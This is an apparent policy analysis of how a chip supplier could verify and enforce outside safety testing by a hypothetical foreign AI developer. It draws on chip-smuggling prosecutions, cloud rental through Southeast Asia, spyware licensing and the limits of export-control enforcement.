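The act would leave much to the Commerce Department, which would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The committee's version did not require location tracking or a remote off-switch, and it let the department waive some provisions. It accepted "periodic" audits at the customer's site as one possible mechanism. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be unannounced, so a company could move incriminating equipment before the auditors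 came. The objection is sound, but the department could meet it by ordering surprise visits. A larger limit for safety rules is that the mechanism only has to detect chips "illegally diverted to destinations of concern", so an untested model trained in Z would not trigger it.

### Who is using them

Megaspeed, a Singapore firm, is under investigation for suspected diversion and denies wrongdoing. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended his company's dealings with the firm by saying that Nvidia had "counted every one" of its chips there. But even a perfect count would not show who was using those chips over a network.

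That requires records of a data centre's customers. Exporters collect evidence about these customers under the November rule, but it comes from the operator, so officials need something to compare it with. Billing records are the obvious choice, because an operator has to know which customer used how many chips, and for how long, to charge for them. Ansari considers these records usable now, but says they cover one provider at a time and miss companies that own their chips, as C does.

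Billing records can also give early warning without anyone reading a customer's code. Ansari describes a proposal in which providers add up each customer's chip-hours and raise an alarm at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million H100-hours. An alarm at a quarter of that would go off after 36 days if one customer used C's whole site.

A customer can avoid detection by splitting its work into smaller jobs. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could have hidden the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, by splitting it into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each. If the jobs were spread over several providers, the providers would have to share records to detect the training run.

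Private conditions are hard to check if nobody writes them down. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) relays a newspaper report that Nvidia's sales staff told cloud providers to keep Chinese customers below half of their business on new contracts. Nvidia has not confirmed the report. The instruction was apparently only verbal, so an auditor would have no text to check compliance against.

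Insiders may know more than any of these records contain. The US Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their reports of export violations. According to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, BIS would have to open an investigation within 60 days of a credible report. The bill still needed the House's approval. If outside testing were a condition of C's licence, an engineer who reported an untested model would be reporting an export violation and might qualify for a payment. The bill's ban on retaliation by employers would probably do little to reassure someone working in Z.

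### Whether C tests its models

C's 20,000 chips together perform 8 × 10^18 useful operations a second, so they reach 10^26 operations in about 145 days. If C starts a training run the day after a yearly inspection, it can finish the run, release the model untested, and have it in public use for seven months before the inspector returns. It could complete two such runs between inspections.

Unannounced visits do better. If each falls on a random day of the year, the chance of missing a particular run is:

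| Visits a year | Chance that none falls during a 145-day run |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 60% |
| 2 | 36% |
| 4 | 13% |
| 6 | 5% |

If three visits were spaced evenly through the year, at least one would always fall during a run of this length. But if C managed to use 8-bit numbers throughout, the run might take only 72 days, and the supplier would need six visits. In either case, an inspector who arrives during a run sees a hall of busy servers, which looks much the same whether C is training a model or answering customers' questions.

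Inspectors therefore need C's records of past work more than they need to see its servers. C has about 175 million chip-hours a year, so to hide a run of 69 million it would have to falsify its records of about 40% of the site's work that year. If C also had to submit monthly statements, the run would account for nearly all the chip-hours in at least three of them before it ended. A yearly audit of complete records would also find the run, but possibly only after the model's release.

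Inspectors can use electricity bills as a rough cross-check. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, C's site would use about 720,000 kilowatt-hours a day at full load, roughly 200 times the daily use of BLOOM's training. C would find it hard to claim that the site was idle, but it could still claim that the chips were running models for customers or simulating the weather. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead an inspector to the wrong conclusion.

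Software that classifies computing jobs can help check compliance. In one test it recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but the users were not trying to evade detection. Nobody has systematically tested such software against people who disguise their jobs.

Once the supplier knows about a model, the tester's report becomes the main evidence. The tester should record a digital fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, so that an inspector can confirm that C released the same model the tester examined. C might retrain the model slightly after the test, which typically takes less than 1% of the original computing power. C's site could supply that much in about a day and a half. No schedule of visits would catch such retraining, so the agreement has to specify which changes require a new test, and the tester needs the right to compare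 fingerprints later.

The supplier's testers can also test a model once C has released it. They might find that it gives dangerous help, but they would not learn whether anyone had tested it before its release. They also cannot test models that C uses only internally.

### How mature the technical checks are

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-point scale. *Currently deployable* means that a working prototype or product exists. *Near-term* mechanisms need engineering but no new research. Those that *require R&D* are plausible but have no working prototype, and *speculative* ones are only concepts. These are the ratings for monitoring and verification:

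| Mechanism | Rating | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable | Needs many staff; can't be continuous |
| Chip location tracking | Near-term in software; requires R&D in tamper-resistant hardware | Possible spoofing |
| Chip registry and trade data | Near-term for a registry; currently deployable for trade data | Identifying each chip securely |
| Cloud providers' records | Currently deployable | Miss privately owned chips |
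| Identity checks on customers | Near-term | Customers can use several providers |
| Power monitoring | Currently deployable as a rough guide; near-term for identifying AI | Can't tell training from other heavy computing |
| Workload classification | Currently deployable with cooperation; near-term against evasion | Users may disguise jobs |
| Counting operations on the chip | Requires R&D | No working prototype |
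| Secure areas on chips that certify what ran there | Requires R&D | Did not yet work across many AI chips |
| Cryptographic proof of how a model was trained | Requires R&D | Not yet provably secure or efficient |
| Separate tamper-proof processor that monitors the AI chip | Requires R&D | Early versions may be insecure |
| Remote checks of a chip's cryptographic licence | Near-term with existing products; requires R&D against hostile states | The owner can attack the chip physically |
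| Shared control, with several parties approving each run | Speculative | No prototype |

The ratings are one engineer's reading of published work, and he doesn't claim that a panel of experts would agree. They date from April 2026, and software tracking has since come into wide use among Nvidia's customers, though that is little evidence of how well it would work against a customer determined to cheat.

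The mechanisms that could check safety directly are the least mature. A secure area on a chip might one day prove that C ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, without revealing the weights. Counting operations on the chip would remove the need to trust C's statements about the size of its runs. Ansari cites an estimate that such features would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. P and the supplier will therefore have to manage without them until the 2030s.

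### Written assurances from military partners

A supplier may accept a written promise instead of checking compliance. In February 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 20 (NSM-20), which required countries receiving American weapons to give written assurances that they would use the weapons in line with international humanitarian law and would not arbitrarily obstruct humanitarian aid that the United States supported. Countries in active armed conflict had 45 days to sign, or deliveries would pause. If an assurance later came into doubt, the responsible secretary had 45 days to propose a response to the president, which could range from seeking a renewed assurance to suspending transfers.

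The State Department reported to Congress on 10 May 2024 on seven countries, including Israel and Ukraine. It said it was "reasonable to assess" that Israel had used American weapons in ways inconsistent with humanitarian law or with best practice for limiting civilian harm. It still found Israel's assurances credible and reliable enough for transfers to continue. The department said it could not reach firm conclusions about individual incidents, partly because Israel had not shared complete information. The Trump administration withdrew the memorandum in February 2025.

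Missing information worked in the recipient's favour here, whereas under the November 2026 chip rule it counts against a data centre. A supplier that accepts a written assurance from P should likewise count missing information against P.

American officials also had a strong reason not to find a breach, because finding one would have required them to recommend a response against a close ally in wartime. P's supplier could ask an independent panel to decide whether C had broken the rule, but choose the response itself. It should also put the requirement in a statute or treaty, because a memorandum lasts only as long as presidents want it to.

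The case doesn't prove that assurances are worthless, because they may have made some recipients more careful in ways no public report records, and the memorandum was in force for only a year.

### Microsoft as enforcer

A company can sometimes act when its government won't. On 6 August 2025 *The Guardian*, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Amnesty International identifies the agency as Unit 8200 and says the unit stored and analysed millions of civilian phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft's standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

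Microsoft had already looked into its work for the Israeli military once. In May, Microsoft (2025) said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees, examined documents, and found no evidence that the defence ministry had broken the company's terms. It also acknowledged that it could not see what customers did with its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on other providers' clouds.

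After the August article, Microsoft hired a law firm and technical consultants for a new review. On 25 September, 50 days after the article, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. He told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the article, including the ministry's use of Azure storage in the Netherlands.

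To respect its customers' privacy, Microsoft examined only its own business records, such as accounts, internal documents and emails, and never opened the ministry's files. Smith thanked *The Guardian* because some of the newspaper's sources outside Microsoft had information the company could not access. Dawn's *Microsoft disables services to Israel defense unit after review* (2025) describes the evidence at that stage as preliminary.

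The case suggests that a provider of hosted services can restrict access precisely, since Microsoft withdrew specific subscriptions from one unit and went on providing cybersecurity to the country. It gives much less reason for confidence about detection, because the first review missed what journalists later found. A developer that hosts models for C would have the same difficulty unless its contract let it examine C's use when there was good reason for suspicion. If C trained its model on its own chips in Z, a foreign developer would have no business records of the training.

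### Graded responses

The supplier needs several possible responses, because breaches vary in severity from a late monthly statement to the release of an untested model. The speeds below are rough judgements.

| Response | Speed | Reversibility | Who else it hurts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consult P and ask C for records | Days | Nothing to reverse | Nobody |
| Send inspectors and require an outside test | A week to a month | Complete | Customers waiting for the model |
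| Suspend C's use of a hosted model's dangerous functions | Hours | Complete | Clients who rely on C for that work |
| Suspend all of C's hosted models and rented computing power | Hours | Good; C can resume most work | C's other clients |
| Hold back C's next chips | Immediate for shipments; none for chips already in Z | Good, though C loses time | Chip sellers and builders |
| Ban all exports to C | Days or weeks to impose; years to take full effect | Slow | C's staff, lenders and clients |
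| Require licences for all of P, or downgrade its status | Weeks or months | Slow | Every company in P that needs chips |
| Demand the chips back | Months, if P cooperates | Poor | Everyone who uses C's services |
| End all supply to P | Hours for services; years for chips | Poor, since P will look for other suppliers | Hospitals, universities and firms throughout P |

The supplier should not have to work through these responses in order. If C is about to release a dangerous model, a month of consultation would be useless, so the supplier should suspend hosted services the same day. The supplier can act on weaker evidence when a response is quick and easy to reverse, but a ban on exports needs a proper finding, because C's lenders may not return when the ban ends.

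Ansari's ratings of the enforcement mechanisms explain why the quick responses involve services. Export controls, controls on chipmaking equipment, licensing based on developers' own reports, and cutting off cloud customers can all be deployed now. A full system for regulating chip production and externally imposed limits on cluster size are near-term, while cluster limits built into the chips are speculative. Off-switches in chips, licences enforced by the hardware, and remote disablement all require R&D. Ansari also considers remote disablement politically speculative, because few states would let a foreign government switch off their data centres. In one proposed design, a chip slows to 1% of its normal speed when its licence expires. At that speed C would need about 40 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but the chips in Z don't have this feature.

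The US has so far been lenient about chips already installed. In May 2026 guidance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said that bona fide data-centre operators could keep using and servicing them until further notice. Governments that tolerate evasion face harsher consequences. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the November rule, lists new licence requirements and a downgrade in the country's export status among the possibilities.

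Suppose C's monthly statements leave 70 million chip-hours unexplained, and a former engineer says that C will release a large untested model next week. On the first day, the supplier asks C for its logs and asks P to order a delay to the release. It also withholds C's next shipment and has developers suspend C's hosted accounts. Unlike the shutdown of June 2026, these measures don't affect the rest of P. Inspectors arrive within the week, and approved testers examine the model.

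If it turns out that C used the chip-hours for customers' work, the supplier restores everything and compensates C for the delay. If C did train the model but lets the testers finish before releasing it, the supplier can restore the accounts and require weekly statements for a year. If C releases the model before the testers finish, a ban on exports to C would be justified. Measures against P as a whole should wait until P's government protects C, for example by refusing to let the inspectors into Z or by declaring the model a defence project.

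## Where restrictions fail in practice

Most evidence of failed AI restrictions concerns chips that reached China through friendly countries. Those cases don't concern testing, but they matter for company C because nobody can hold an unknown buyer of diverted chips to a testing duty.

### Chips diverted through partner states

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is 33 times C's order and roughly a third of China's total.

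Epoch's researchers estimated the figure in two ways. For the export-side estimate, they added up the chips that indictments and journalists described as diverted or missing, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. They reduced this total to account for false allegations and scaled it up on the assumption that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered. For the China-side estimate, they multiplied the likely number of black-market dealers by the number of chips each one seems to sell. The median was 530,000 for the export-side estimate and 700,000 for the China-side estimate.

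The two results agree fairly well, but they share some cases. The detection rate is mostly a guess, informed by studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, and Epoch allows for anything from 10% to 80%.

SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia hardware has reached China, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause*. SemiAnalysis has not disclosed the number of chips, so the comparison with Epoch's range depends on what the gigawatts include. If they count only the chips' own power, the total could be 1.5 million B200s, equal to about 3.4 million H100s, which is much higher than Epoch's range. If they also count cooling and other equipment, at about 1.5 kilowatts per H100, the total is about a million H100s, which is within it.

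Nvidia calls smuggling a "nonfactor". Its spokesperson said in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* that recent court cases involved less than half of one percent of controlled products. Court cases cover only the smuggling that investigators found, so this doesn't contradict Epoch. Even half of one percent of 20 million chips would be 100,000, five times what C wants.

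The largest prosecution shows how servers can reach China through a partner state. The Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that three men linked to an American server maker used a Southeast Asian company as a false customer. The company bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025, and a logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes for China. At least $510 million worth went there over a few weeks in April and May 2025. By Epoch's conversion, those servers equal about 29,000 H100s. If all were connected, they could have performed 10^26 operations in a little over three months. The indictment became public ten months after the shipments.

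The men allegedly filled a warehouse with thousands of non-working copies of the servers to satisfy auditors. Surveillance cameras recorded one of the men, Ting-Wei Sun, and a broker using a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers onto the copies before a Commerce Department inspection. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* reports that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, has pleaded not guilty and that Alibaba denies having received the chips.

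A random check of serial numbers would have failed in that warehouse, because the inspector would have found a matching sticker every time. Inspectors in zone Z should therefore make the chosen servers run a calculation that only real chips could finish in time.

The scheme also left signs that an official could have noticed without a site visit. According to the indictment, the customer had no capacity to store or use so many servers. C's 20,000 chips would draw about 30 megawatts, so a licensing officer could ask to see C's contract for that much electricity before approving the first shipment. A customer's history can be just as revealing. Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips* describes a Texas company, Hao Global, that had been inactive for ten years when it began ordering Nvidia chips in October 2024. It bought or tried to buy $160.8 million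 worth, sent some through Singapore and Malaysia, and got about $50 million worth into China. KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025) adds that more than $50 million of its funding came from companies and people with ties to China.

Trade records are of limited help in detecting chip smuggling. Researchers at the American non-profit C4ADS (2026) searched Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data. They found valuable shipments with suspiciously round prices and no recorded weight or freight cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold*. But the shipments they traced through Vietnam, India and Malaysia over four years came to only $13.4 million, a tiny fraction of what the American indictment alleges about one customer. Detection also still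 depends partly on chance. Taiwanese investigators were looking into drug smuggling when they came across an alleged scheme to export 130 Nvidia servers, 74 of which had already reached China.

### Renting chips in Southeast Asia

Chinese companies could use Nvidia chips over the internet without smuggling them. Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that Alibaba, ByteDance and others seem to have trained their most advanced models this way, mainly on chips in Southeast Asia. They could also have rented chips in the United States, but Carnegie thinks they preferred third countries because the US government can collect intelligence more easily at home.

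The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected remote access to supply a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's total, including chips used abroad, at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. A quarter of that would be 700,000, about as much as Epoch's central estimate for smuggling. The estimates use different methods and dates, so the match may be a coincidence, but rental was clearly a substantial route.

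Customs officers would have found nothing wrong in these data centres, since every chip was at its declared location. The commercial warning sign was that a data centre in a small economy had far more chips than local customers could use and sent most of its bills to one or two foreign customers. P's regulator could look for the same pattern in Z by asking operators what share of their income comes from their largest customers.

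BIS could have responded earlier. Carnegie points out that BIS already had the authority to attach conditions on cloud services to its chip licences but had not used it. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that Chinese companies hurried to secure capacity abroad as the November 2026 rule approached. Any restriction that companies can see coming encourages this kind of rush. A supplier can reduce it by announcing that contracts signed after a certain date will get no transition period.

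SemiAnalysis argues against banning rental altogether. It reasons that American officials can watch a Chinese developer that rents from a trusted provider and cut it off if necessary, whereas a developer that can't rent will put its money into Chinese chips. The argument is stronger for safety rules than for rivalry with China, because supervised rental still supplies a rival with computing power. For safety rules, the provider can require that models be tested before each large run, which gives it more control than a supplier has over chips it has sold.

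### Licences that don't restrain the user

Israel's control of spyware shows the risk of examining every customer before a sale but not monitoring them afterwards. The Israeli company NSO Group makes Pegasus, which can take over a phone without any action by its owner and read its messages or switch on its microphone. NSO needs a licence from Israel's defence ministry for each export. It sells only to governments, which promise to use Pegasus against terrorism and serious crime.

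In July 2021 a group of news organisations, working with Amnesty International and the French non-profit Forbidden Stories, published an investigation of a leaked list of about 50,000 phone numbers. They believed NSO's customers had selected the numbers as possible targets, and they identified some as belonging to journalists, activists and politicians. Amnesty's technicians examined 67 phones and found traces of NSO's Pegasus spyware, or of attempts to install it, on 37. NSO denied that the list showed its customers' targets. The traces on the phones are much better evidence of targeting than the list is.

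In most of these cases, the approved buyers were themselves the problem, whereas Project Raven went wrong when the work moved to a company without a licence. When the ministry made its decision, it knew who would own Pegasus but not whose phone a police force would open two years later.

In November 2021 the United States responded by putting NSO on its Entity List. That month the Israeli newspaper *Calcalist* reported that Israel had also cut the number of countries eligible to buy its cyber tools, from 102 to 37. Saudi Arabia, the UAE, Morocco and Mexico were among those that lost eligibility. In December the ministry also tightened the declaration that buyers must sign, spelling out what counts as terrorism or serious crime.

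A shorter list helps by keeping out governments with bad records, but it is still a judgement about countries. A partner with courts, a free press and respectable allies can still use a capability in ways its supplier did not intend. Spain was reportedly among the 37. In April 2022 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that more than 60 people connected with Catalan politics had been targeted with Pegasus. Spain's intelligence chief told a parliamentary committee that her agency had hacked 18 people, each with a judge's approval, which left most of the cases unexplained.

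Israel kept some control after delivery. *The New York Times* reported in January 2022 that the defence ministry let Saudi Arabia's licence for NSO's spyware lapse in 2020. NSO could then no longer maintain the system, and it began to break down. The crown prince telephoned Israel's prime minister, who was seeking Saudi help with his agreements with other Arab states, and the ministry renewed the licence. If the account is right, withholding maintenance worked well technically, but Israel gave up the restriction because it valued Saudi diplomatic help more.

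Two signs of this kind of failure are that the supplier never refuses a renewal and that it always first learns of abuse from victims or journalists. In C's case, P's approval as a country and C's approval as a company should each expire, and C should have to produce its testers' reports to renew them. The supplier also needs someone to do what Amnesty's technicians did, with the right to examine C's released models without first asking C or P.

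### Substitutes

A restriction is less effective when the partner can get something similar elsewhere, as it often can with finished models. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, were a few months behind the leading closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar gap in July, but it measured only cyber tasks. Open models may lag by different amounts at different tasks, so the gap could be wide in the skill a supplier worries about even if the average is small. Later in July, the Chinese company Moonshot launched Kimi K3, which Business Standard describes as a major step towards closing the gap.

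Partners' own models partly depend on open-weight models. In September 2025, an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on an open-weight model from Alibaba. C could build a model the same way in Z with little computing power.

With chips, by contrast, P might get a politically symbolic shipment from Huawei but could hardly build a large AI industry that way, at least for a few years. The Hudson Institute, an American think tank that favours tight controls on China, cites estimates that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips in 2026, against about 6.9 million from American companies. It also says that Huawei's newest chip is still behind Nvidia's 2022 H100. If a B300 does the work of a little over two H100s, an order the size of C's would take somewhere between 5% and 15% of Huawei's annual output, and C would be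 bidding against every Chinese developer for it.

So substitution defeats some safety rules and leaves others alone:

| Safety rule | C downloads an open-weight model | C buys chips from a rival supplier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside test of a model that C trains from scratch above 10^26 operations | Still works for any such model | Only P's law can enforce it |
| Outside test of a model that C adapts | Fails if the rule counts only C's own operations | Fails in the same way, and the supplier loses its licence condition |
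| Limits on a hosted model's dangerous functions | Fail for anything the open model can do | Still work |
| Logs of how C uses a model | Fail, because only C has them | Still work for hosted models |
| Protection of a closed model's weights against theft | Still works | Still works |

Only the failure in the second row can be fixed by redrafting. The illustrative clause for P counts all the operations used to train a model, including those somebody else performed before C downloaded it, so C would have to get an adapted model tested if training the original took enough operations. P's own statute might count only the operations on C's servers, in which case C could release a very capable model after reporting a very small run. A supplier should therefore check which operations a law counts before it looks at the threshold. Developers sometimes don't disclose how much computing power they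 used, so the clause could also require a test whenever an adapted model scores above an agreed level on a set of dangerous tasks.

A supervisor might first notice substitution in the usage records of the hosted model's developer. If C's requests fall by 90% in a month while its business grows, C has found another model. This breaches no rule, but threatening to cut off C's access will no longer have much effect, and the supplier should find out which model C now uses.

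American politicians have discussed restricting Chinese open models since Kimi K3 appeared. Restrictions might keep the models out of American companies, but they would not affect a copy in Z, and someone would only have to carry it there once.

### When the supplier doesn't enforce

The rental business grew partly because the American government allowed it. Carnegie suggests that one reason was that officials did not yet see remote access as an imminent threat. Commercial pressure also worked against restrictions. Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, and SemiAnalysis reports that Nvidia and Oracle opposed the Remote Access Security Act. When BIS announced that other parts of the government had written the rule, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips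 in overseas data centres*).

Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is under investigation for suspected chip diversion and denies sending chips to China. Epoch notes that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at the company's sites. There may be an innocent explanation for the gap of about 50,000, but officials have not publicly given one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism for leaving Megaspeed off the Entity List.

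Sometimes a supplier changes its mind about the goal. The January 2026 policy that let Nvidia apply to sell H200s to China could permit exports of up to a million chips, according to the Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). An H200 has about the same computing power as an H100, so legal sales under this policy could give China more computing power than smugglers had, by Epoch's central estimate. Sales seem to have been limited so far, partly because China discourages its companies from buying. The American government also charges 25% on H200 sales, which gives it a financial interest in approving them. P's negotiators will know this, so they may doubt American officials who warn that it would be dangerous for C to skip a test.

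#### The Emirati investment

The most disputed case concerns the UAE. EnterpriseAM reports that Aryam Investment 1, an Abu Dhabi company, paid $500 million for a 49% stake in World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto venture. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in January 2026 that Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the UAE's national security adviser, backed Aryam, and that the parties signed the deal four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in 2025. Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs G42. The framework for American chip exports to the UAE followed in May 2025, and G42's exemption from licensing in July 2026.

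Those concerned deny any connection. World Liberty's spokesman said neither Trump nor his envoy Steve Witkoff was involved in the deal, and that it gave nobody influence over government policy. The White House said there was no conflict of interest because the president's children manage his assets. Trump said he did not know about the deal and that his sons were handling the business.

The order of events fits both the suspicion and a simpler account. The UAE became a Major Defense Partner of the United States in September 2024, under the previous president. It had offered large investments, and a BIS export control officer stationed there works with the Emirati authorities. Democratic lawmakers said before the November 2026 elections that they would investigate if they won control of Congress. Without internal documents, an outsider can't tell whether the money changed a decision.

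The conflict of interest weakens the supplier's position even if it did not affect any decision. If the United States threatened to remove G42 from its list over an untested model and then backed down, nobody could be sure whether the conflict was the reason. Officials could protect themselves by publishing the requirements for gaining or keeping a recipient's status, and by having someone without a family or financial interest sign the decision.

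#### Too few people

Enforcement also needs money, and the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found that BIS's enforcement budget had shrunk in real terms even as its workload grew sharply after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Congress gave BIS about $235 million for the 2026 fiscal year, an increase of more than a fifth, but that has to cover controls on everything from machine tools to missile parts. The servers in the single alleged scheme involving Super Micro cost ten times that amount. BIS also has only about a dozen officers abroad.

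Adding a testing condition to C's licence would give these people one more thing to check, and they have no training in it. A supplier could charge a fee on each licensed chip and reserve the money for inspectors and model testers. At $100 a chip, C's order would raise $2 million, enough to pay several specialists for a few years, while adding little to C's costs. A supervisor can judge whether the staff is large enough by measuring how long credible reports wait before someone acts on them. If the wait is longer than the five months C needs for a training run, C could finish a run before anyone acts, and the condition would be largely unenforced.

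### Moves towards independence

For years, partners have talked about depending less on American technology. In *Global Compute and National Security*, Egan (2025) warned that heavy use of restrictions could alienate allies and encourage rival supply chains, and noted that even close allies were calling for computing power from elsewhere. The partners' case for reducing their dependence became much stronger in June 2026, when they suddenly lost access to Anthropic's models.

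The European Commission announced its best-known plan for AI infrastructure in February 2025, more than a year before the shutdown. It would put €20 billion into "AI gigafactories", data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. These would reduce Europe's dependence on American cloud companies but not on American chips, since no European company makes a comparable one. After June, the EU's clearest action on Anthropic's models was to negotiate for access to them, which its cybersecurity agency had by September. The EU would have had less reason to spend the summer negotiating if it had expected to replace those models soon.

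The Gulf states also speak of independence while tying themselves more closely to the United States. G42's subsidiary Core42 raised $550 million in June and is expanding a site in New York state from 18 to 60 megawatts. The Abu Dhabi fund MGX has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute told EnterpriseAM that the region will gain autonomy over time by becoming part of America's computing network. Saudi Arabia has kept another option open by letting Huawei run a cloud service there since 2023.

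The backlash may still do harm. Data centres take years to build and chips take longer, so six months of evidence could only have shown announcements. An early sign of harm would be a change in what partners ask for. If P's government stops asking for cheaper hosted access and starts asking for weights, or requires its hospitals to be able to run on a second supplier's model, it is preparing for its current supplier to fail it. Spending is better evidence than speeches, and the best evidence is where a ministry runs its essential software.

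The supplier can address most of this by being predictable. P has little reason to pay for an inferior national model if it knows which acts would end C's access, how much notice others would get, and that the hospitals would keep their access.

### Whether restriction makes partners less safe

Some critics argue that restricting access defeats its own purpose, because users in P who lose a hosted model with safeguards and logs will download an open-weight model that has neither. The supplier would then know less about what happens in P and have no access left to withdraw.

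Open-weight models lack those protections, but how much that matters depends on who switches to them. An ordinary company in P that uses a model to summarise contracts does no more harm with an open one, so restricting its access only loses the supplier a customer. Someone who wants to attack a bank would probably prefer an open model anyway, because it keeps no logs, and would return to a closed one only for what the open one can't do. Restriction matters most for users who need the leading model's extra ability.

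For that group, a lag of a few months is useful if defenders act during it. Suppose a new closed model can find a kind of software flaw that open models won't be able to find for another four months. If the developer first limits this function to network defenders, they have four months to repair the most important systems before everyone can look for the same flaws. If they spend those months waiting for access, as ENISA did, the delay protects P's networks much less than it should. A supplier that restricts a capability therefore has to give its partners' defenders early access, or the restriction will only postpone the harm.

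The evidence for leverage is firmer, but it comes from arms exports. Canada and Australia tightened their laws because they wanted American technology and had no good substitute. Advanced chips mostly lack good substitutes today too. The most capable hosted models lack them for only a few months at a time, and ordinary models almost always have one. The most direct test of the critics' claim would be to measure how many users moved to open models during the June shutdown, but nobody has yet published such a figure. The shutdown lasted less than three weeks, which is too short for most organisations to change suppliers.

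Egan recommends a compromise in which the United States would keep the most advanced training at home and among its closest allies, and would generously supply partners with computing power below that level. A supplier worried about testing could set different terms depending on whether substitutes exist. C could use ordinary hosted models on the same terms as any customer, because it would just switch to an open model if cut off. Its access to large numbers of new chips, and to functions that no open model yet has, would depend on the outside test. The supplier would have to revise the list of functions that depend on the test every few months, removing each one once C could download an open model that has it. P would need to see the revisions, or it would conclude that the conditions had some other purpose.
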